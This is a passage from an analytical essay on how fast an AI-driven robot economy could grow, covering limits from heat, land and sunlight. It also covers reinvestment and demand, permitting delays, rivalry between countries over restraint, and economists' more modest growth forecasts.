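Davidson and Hadshar got more extreme results by extending learning curves until robots reached the limit of Earth's energy supply. Their estimates of the final doubling time range from less than a second to a few days, with a middle estimate of a few hours. The shortest is impossible for anything that runs on sunlight. Binder's film, with no cables or batteries, would double in about 20 hours if production took as much energy as it does now, and in six hours if it took the thermodynamic minimum. Learning curves don't account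 for such limits, so they are a poor guide after many doublings.

If a superintelligence could develop nanotechnology quickly, it might not need large numbers of ordinary robots. Forethought's author accepted some chance of skipping the robot stage. The difficulty of building humanoids would then matter very little, but growth would depend on a technology with far less evidence behind it.

### Heat, land and sunlight

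Physical limits also restrict how large an economy on Earth could become, regardless of how fast it grows. An economy that doubled every decade would eventually reach the same limits as one that doubled every month.

Almost all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. Davidson and Hadshar warn that Earth would become uninhabitable if it produced significantly more energy than it receives from the Sun, but serious warming would begin at much lower levels. People now use about 18 terawatts (TW), or 18 trillion watts, which is about 0.035 watts for each square metre of the planet. If fusion or fission raised this to about 1,900 TW, the extra heat would be about 3.7 watts per square metre, roughly the same as from doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. That would warm the planet by around 3°C, even though 1,900 TW is only about 1% of the sunlight reaching Earth.

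Solar panels add less heat on dark ground, which would have absorbed most of the sunlight anyway, than on desert sand, which reflects more of it. Suppose sand reflects 35% of the light and a panel reflects 10%. With average sunlight of 200 watts per square metre, the panel absorbs an extra 50 watts, slightly more than the 40 watts of electricity it produces. Covering deserts with panels could therefore warm the planet about as much as producing the same power from fusion, unless engineers made other surfaces more reflective.

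The table compares these limits with present energy use. It generously assumes that all of Earth is as sunny as the sites in Binder's design and ignores losses in storage and transmission.

| Limit | Power | Compared with today | Doublings | Time at 16 days per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waste heat equal to a doubling of carbon dioxide | 1,900 TW | about 100 times | 6.7 | 3.5 months |
| Panels on all land | 6,000 TW | about 330 times | 8.4 | 4.5 months |
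| Panels on the whole surface, including oceans | 20,000 TW | about 1,100 times | 10.1 | 5.5 months |

Supplying today's 18 TW would take about 680,000 square kilometres of solar panels, after allowing for storage and a 1,000 km power line. That is slightly less than the area of Texas, or half a per cent of the world's land. Land would not be scarce for the first few doublings, but each doubling would take as much new land as the panels already covered. After six, panels would cover about 30% of all land and would compete for it with farms, forests and cities.

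Davidson and Hadshar estimate that 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could run 100 trillion humanoid robots, if each used as little energy as a human body. Collecting that much power would require covering about half of the planet's surface, including oceans, with panels like Binder's. Today's humanoids need about ten times as much power as a human body, and the estimate excludes the power used by the factories that make them. The true limit is probably much lower, though it would still allow far more robots than people.

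Energy use is only a rough measure of an economy's size, because better technology could produce more from each megajoule. But the table shows that very short doubling times couldn't last long on Earth. An economy that doubled every year would reach the heat limit in under seven years, and one that doubled every 16 days in under four months. Growth would have to move into space to continue much beyond these limits.

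## Whether the investment would be made and permitted

Physical limits would allow output on Earth to double several times, but it would grow that much only if owners reinvested it, someone wanted the products and governments allowed the construction. Binder mostly sets these choices aside and calculates what an economy could do if it put everything into growth. Vasco Grilo remarked, when he reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, that one can infer very little from this about how likely such growth is.

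### How much people would consume

*The AI industrial explosion* includes a standard economic model of saving, named after the mathematician Frank Ramsey. In this model output grows at the rate

*g* = (*r* − *ρ*) / *η*,

where *r* is the self-reproduction rate, *ρ* is the discount rate (how much less people care about consumption for each year they have to wait) and *η* is their aversion to uneven consumption. If *η* is 1, doubling someone's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar to them. If it is 2, the value falls to a quarter.

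The formula comes from weighing a little more consumption now against a little more later. Whatever people reinvest grows at the rate *r*. But they care less about the future, by *ρ* a year, and an extra dollar will mean less to them as they get richer, by *ηg* a year. Under the best plan, the return exactly covers both, so *r* = *ρ* + *ηg*.

Estimates of *η* mostly run from 1 to 2. Binder cites a survey of more than 200 economists in which the most common answer was 1 and the average was 1.35. The table applies the formula to Binder's rate of 0.59 a year, which includes construction lags and costlier mining at emergency utilisation.

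| Discount rate | Aversion to uneven consumption | Growth rate per year | Doubling time | Share of net output reinvested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1 | 0.57 | 1.2 years | 97% |
| 0.02 | 1.5 | 0.38 | 1.8 years | 64% |
| 0.10 | 1.5 | 0.33 | 2.1 years | 55% |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.25 | 2.8 years | 42% |
| 0.30 | 1.5 | 0.19 | 3.6 years | 33% |

The middle row matches, within rounding, the example in Binder's series, where saving decisions lower growth from 0.59 to 0.32 a year and output doubles in 2.2 years. The last row would apply if people saw about a one-in-four chance each year of losing everything to war or confiscation. Binder acknowledges that such risks could matter a lot, and the arrival of superintelligence might well create them.

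Binder tells a general audience that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months. That implies doubling every ten months with full reinvestment, roughly his result before he adds construction lags and costlier mining. With those included, an economy reinvesting half its output would double in a little over two years.

Investing even half of output would be a lot. The United States puts about 18% of its GDP into private investment, and much of that only replaces what has worn out. China has invested more than 40% for most of the past two decades, an exceptional share for a large economy. A return of 59% a year might lead people to invest more, though, since neither country has ever offered savers anything close to that.

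The formula also treats the economy as one planner, but real owners would reinvest different shares of what they earn. Suppose a tenth of all capital belongs to people who reinvest everything, and the owners of the rest reinvest half. At Binder's rate, the first group would own half of all capital after about seven and a half years, and the economy's growth rate would be moving towards that of their capital. Unless taxes prevented this, long-run growth would depend more on the most patient or ambitious owners than on the average household's taste for spending.

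Saving matters less during the changeover from today's industry, because machinery is then scarcer than money. Binder calculates that, with average construction lags of six months, reinvesting only half of GDP would delay the first doubling of energy supply from 4.1 years to 4.3, and reinvesting 30% would delay it to 5.3. Even if people consumed 80% of GDP, energy supply would double in under six years at emergency utilisation. This figure leaves out construction lags, which would probably add a year and a half or more.

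Holding consumption at today's level would become harder to defend every year. By the fourth year of Binder's fastest plan, the economy would be reinvesting nearly 90% of its output while households got nothing extra. He doesn't expect any real economy to do this for so long, but his argument doesn't require it, since reinvesting more than about 70% of output hardly speeds up the first doubling.

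### Who would buy it all

A reader of Binder's series asked who would buy a car every other day. The reader argued that companies now make things because someone at the end of the supply chain wants them, so as long as people stay in control, the economy should grow only as fast as people's demand for stuff.

One reply is that people want much more than they have. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. That estimate leaves out things few people can afford now, such as custom-built mansions and round-the-clock personal care. A tenfold increase is 3.3 doublings, so people shouldn't run out of things to want before output has grown that much.

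A lack of income might limit demand. If robots took over most jobs, many people who wanted these goods would have no wages to buy them with. Another commenter worried that this would happen just as the investment boom pushed up interest rates and the prices of energy and materials. Governments could tax the owners of the machines and share out the money. If they didn't, demand would come mostly from the owners, who are few and have limited time to consume.

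A different reply is that an automated economy doesn't need consumers. One commenter compared it to Factorio, a computer game in which the player builds ever larger automatic factories whether or not anyone wants the products. Steelworks and machine makers can sell to each other. This is physically possible, but investors pay for steelworks because they expect someone to want the output eventually. If they thought final demand would run out after four doublings, they would stop building a year or two before that, because factories built any later would never earn back their cost.

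Governments are the most plausible buyers whose demand has no obvious limit. The commenter pointed out that an arms race can absorb any amount of output, as can a project to remake the world to fit a religion or ideology. The reader found these scenarios too unusual to count as the normal extension of today's economy, but at the height of the Second World War, the US government spent about 40% of the country's output on the war.

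The demand objection is therefore weak for about the first three doublings of output, unless incomes collapse, and much stronger after that. Ten doublings would multiply output a thousandfold, and households seem unlikely to use that much. Growth on that scale would need rulers or owners who wanted weapons, computing or space colonies for their own sake.

### Permits, power lines and neighbours

Binder's construction times leave out permits, but Forethought's summary of his podcast interview describes roughly annual doubling as possible even under heavy regulation. That is reasonable if regulation only adds compliance costs, because the input-output tables record what American companies spent in 2017 while complying with American law. This reasoning doesn't account for the time companies spend waiting for permits, or for projects that never get them.

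Grid connections and permits can take years. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that a typical US power plant project completed in 2023 had started operating nearly five years after requesting a grid connection, compared with under two years in 2008. Federal environmental impact statements, which large projects need if they involve federal land, money or permits, took an average of four and a half years between 2010 and 2018. In 2023, Congress set a two-year deadline for most of them. SunZia, a power line from New Mexico to Arizona, took about 17 years to go from proposal to construction.

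Tesla's factories offer a rough comparison between countries. The company built its Shanghai plant in eight months, but its plant at Grünheide, near Berlin, took about two years from the clearing of the site to its opening in March 2022. Tesla built much of the German plant under provisional permits while the authorities considered objections. In February 2024, local residents voted against an expansion by almost two to one. The vote wasn't binding, and the council approved a smaller expansion three months later.

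Data centres face similar trouble. Texas, where new projects have usually connected to the grid faster than in the rest of the country, paused grid approvals for data centres in August 2026. Such a pause doesn't stop anyone from building robot factories, but robots controlled from data centres would be useless without the computing. Companies can sometimes avoid the queue by generating their own power. In 2024, xAI ran gas turbines at its Memphis data centre before it had air-pollution permits, which led to protests and a threatened lawsuit. The county approved 15 turbines in July 2025.

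Regulators would have less reason to restrict robots in sealed factories, which can't injure passers-by. Trucks, cranes and construction robots working near the public would probably face rules more like those for robotaxis. In October 2023, California suspended the robotaxi company Cruise's permits to carry passengers without a driver, three weeks after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian along the road. General Motors stopped funding the service the following year, while Cruise's competitor Waymo kept expanding.

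How much these delays would slow growth depends on whether companies could apply early. Waiting for a permit ties up mostly paperwork, rather than the steel and concrete tied up by a construction delay. If an economy were doubling every 1.2 years, a five-year queue would barely slow growth as long as companies had already applied to build 18 times the existing capacity. But agencies would have to handle all those applications, and they have struggled with far fewer. At the end of 2023, the US queue held about 2,600 gigawatts of power plants and batteries, twice the capacity of all existing American plants. Historically, only about a fifth of the projects that joined the queue were completed.

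That backlog would help somewhat at the start of a changeover. Building everything in the queue would have roughly doubled US electricity generation, so the first doubling might not have to wait for new applications, but later doublings would. If an agency could approve only a fixed number of projects a year, growth would become linear, as in the earlier example of a self-copying factory with a fixed supply of imported parts.

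AI could write and review applications quickly, but public hearings, elections and court cases would still move at a human pace unless governments changed the law. Governments have done this in emergencies, and faster growth would give them a reason to do it again. Judging from these cases, I think the approval process would delay the factories by some years in most democracies, and by much less where support for them was strong.

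### Rivalry and restraint

Binder thinks regulation would slow the build-out but probably couldn't stop it. If one US state banned the robots, companies would build them in a neighboring state. If the United States gave them up and China didn't, China would soon have a vastly larger industrial base. Even if both countries agreed to stop, they would have to keep every other country from importing or developing the technology, and any country that built the robots anyway would gain enormously.

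A country that reinvested less than its rival would quickly fall behind. In an example from *The AI industrial explosion*, two countries start at the same size and could each grow at a rate of 0.80 a year, but one reinvests everything and the other only half. After two years the first produces about twice as much as the second. A government that feared its neighbour might therefore find it hard to let its people consume more, and harder still to ban the machines.

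Some governments may also find it easier than others to push growth. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast conversation between Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill, discusses whether authoritarian regimes might have a structural advantage, so that one could lose the race to AGI but still become industrially dominant. They might, because they can override local objections and hold down consumption. The comparison between Shanghai and Grünheide fits this idea, but two factories are weak evidence.

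Countries sometimes turn down useful technology while their rivals keep it. Germany closed its last nuclear power stations in April 2023, while France still got most of its electricity from reactors and China was building more. This supports only half of Binder's argument, since competition didn't force Germany to keep its reactors, but Germany's choice didn't stop other countries from using theirs. The stakes were also far lower than they would be with robots that could double an economy in a year.

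International agreements to limit weapons have a mixed record. In 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their battleships and largely stop building new ones for ten years. The limits held until Japan withdrew at the end of 1936. Battleships took years to build in shipyards that were easy to observe, so cheating was difficult. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a large biological weapons programme after signing it.

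Power stations, steelworks and mines are hard to hide, like battleships and unlike biological weapons. A country starting from today's industry would also need about four years to double its energy supply, so its rivals would have time to notice and respond. One Dutch company makes all EUV lithography machines, and Chinese companies make nearly all humanoid robots. A few governments could therefore enforce a limit at first, if they wanted to.

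Enforcing an agreement would get harder with time. Once a country's industry had shifted towards machinery and metals, a violation that went unnoticed for six months could increase its output by about a third. Even during that shift, machine production could double within months, so inspectors would have to watch machine-tool plants as well as power stations. An agreement made before the first doubling looks much more stable than one made after the third, when Binder's claim that someone would always say yes is most convincing.

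Restraint would also slow economic growth. Sytsma (2025) tried to estimate by how much in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, written for the research organisation RAND. He compared a "Tool World", where AI only assists people, with an "Agent World", where it can replace them and make copies of itself. Across many simulations of the years from 2025 to 2045, the Agent World's economy grew faster by a mean of 3.8 percentage points a year and a median of 2.6. Restricting AI to tools would have to bring other benefits worth 1.2 to 2.8 times today's annual GDP to make up for the slower growth.

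Restraint would be worth that price if it lowered the chance of a catastrophe by 6 to 14 percentage points, assuming the catastrophe would cost 20 years of GDP. Sytsma assumes that Agent World is safe and that its transition goes smoothly, so the true price could be lower. But the price would be higher if Agent World grew faster, and his average growth rates for it, 4–6% a year, are far below Binder's. He cites work by Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) in which adopting a risky technology gradually can be the best policy, because it gives people time to learn about the dangers. A single government can do this only if its rivals don't use the time to get ahead.

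### Why many economists expect modest growth

The best-known modest forecast comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu, who published *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* in 2024. He estimated that AI could affect about 20% of work and that automating 23% of this would be profitable within ten years. If companies saved about 14% of the cost of those tasks, productivity would rise by

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.14 ≈ 0.6–0.7%

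over the whole decade. Additional investment brings the gain in GDP to about 1%. Binder objects that this essentially freezes AI at its 2023 abilities for ten years. The objection is fair, because nearly all of the result comes from the small share of tasks that Acemoglu expected AI to take over. His method is also suited to small changes, so raising that share to 100% wouldn't tell us how an economy that manufactures its own workers would grow.

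Others expect AI to become much more capable and still predict modest growth. Conversable Economist, a blog by the managing editor of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, summarises the version of Jones's argument that the journal published in summer 2026. American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, even as electric light, engines, antibiotics and computers were introduced. Software accounts for about 2% of the economy, so making it free would help but wouldn't transform total output.

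All of this depends on weak links. In Jones's account, most of them are tasks that machines can't yet do, and capable robots would remove many of these. The blog adds some that robots would not remove, such as land, natural resources, and organisational and political change, but it doesn't estimate how much they would slow growth. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) also traces most of the disagreement to weak links.

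The historical record is poor evidence about how machines that can do every job would affect growth. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate about explosive growth, one side points out that electricity, modern chemistry and computers barely show up on a chart of US growth. Tamay Besiroglu replies that AI could substitute for human labour itself. The earlier technologies made workers more productive but did not add workers, so their record is good evidence only about AI as a tool.

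Surveys give similar numbers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 69 leading economists, 52 AI experts, 38 unusually accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The median respondent in every group, including employees of AI companies, expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 but annual GDP growth of 2.5%, compared with standard forecasts of 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run. Respondents may have had many different reasons for this, including doubts that robots will be ready by 2030, so the result doesn't conflict with fast growth later.

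| Forecast | Effect on growth | What mainly keeps it low |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | GDP about 1% higher after ten years | AI automates few tasks |
| Jones and Tonetti | output 4% above trend by 2040 | slow automation and weak links |
| Forecasting Research Institute | 2.5% growth a year | respondents' reasons vary |
| Sytsma's Tool World | 0.2 percentage points a year above the baseline | AI cannot, or may not, replace workers |

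None of these forecasts relies mainly on weak demand. Only Sytsma's assumes a decision to hold AI back, and its result would be the same if AI instead weren't good enough. The forecasts give reasons to doubt that full automation will come soon, but they hardly cover what would happen afterward. Trammell and Korinek consider that case and find that growth would rise dramatically.

Economic models differ most on the stage before full automation. In the model in Epoch AI's *AI and Explosive Growth Redux*, growth passes 30% a year once machines do 50–70% of tasks, whereas Jones thinks machines would first have to take over the vast majority of weak links, the tasks that limit output. Part of the difference comes from the elasticity of substitution, which is about 0.6 in Epoch AI's model and 0.3 in the latest version of Jones and Tonetti's. A lower value means tighter bottlenecks. Epoch AI reports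 that even much tighter bottlenecks usually don't prevent the acceleration in its model, but it also calls the result far too aggressive to be plausible. The model leaves out obstacles to investment such as waits for grid connections and local votes against projects.
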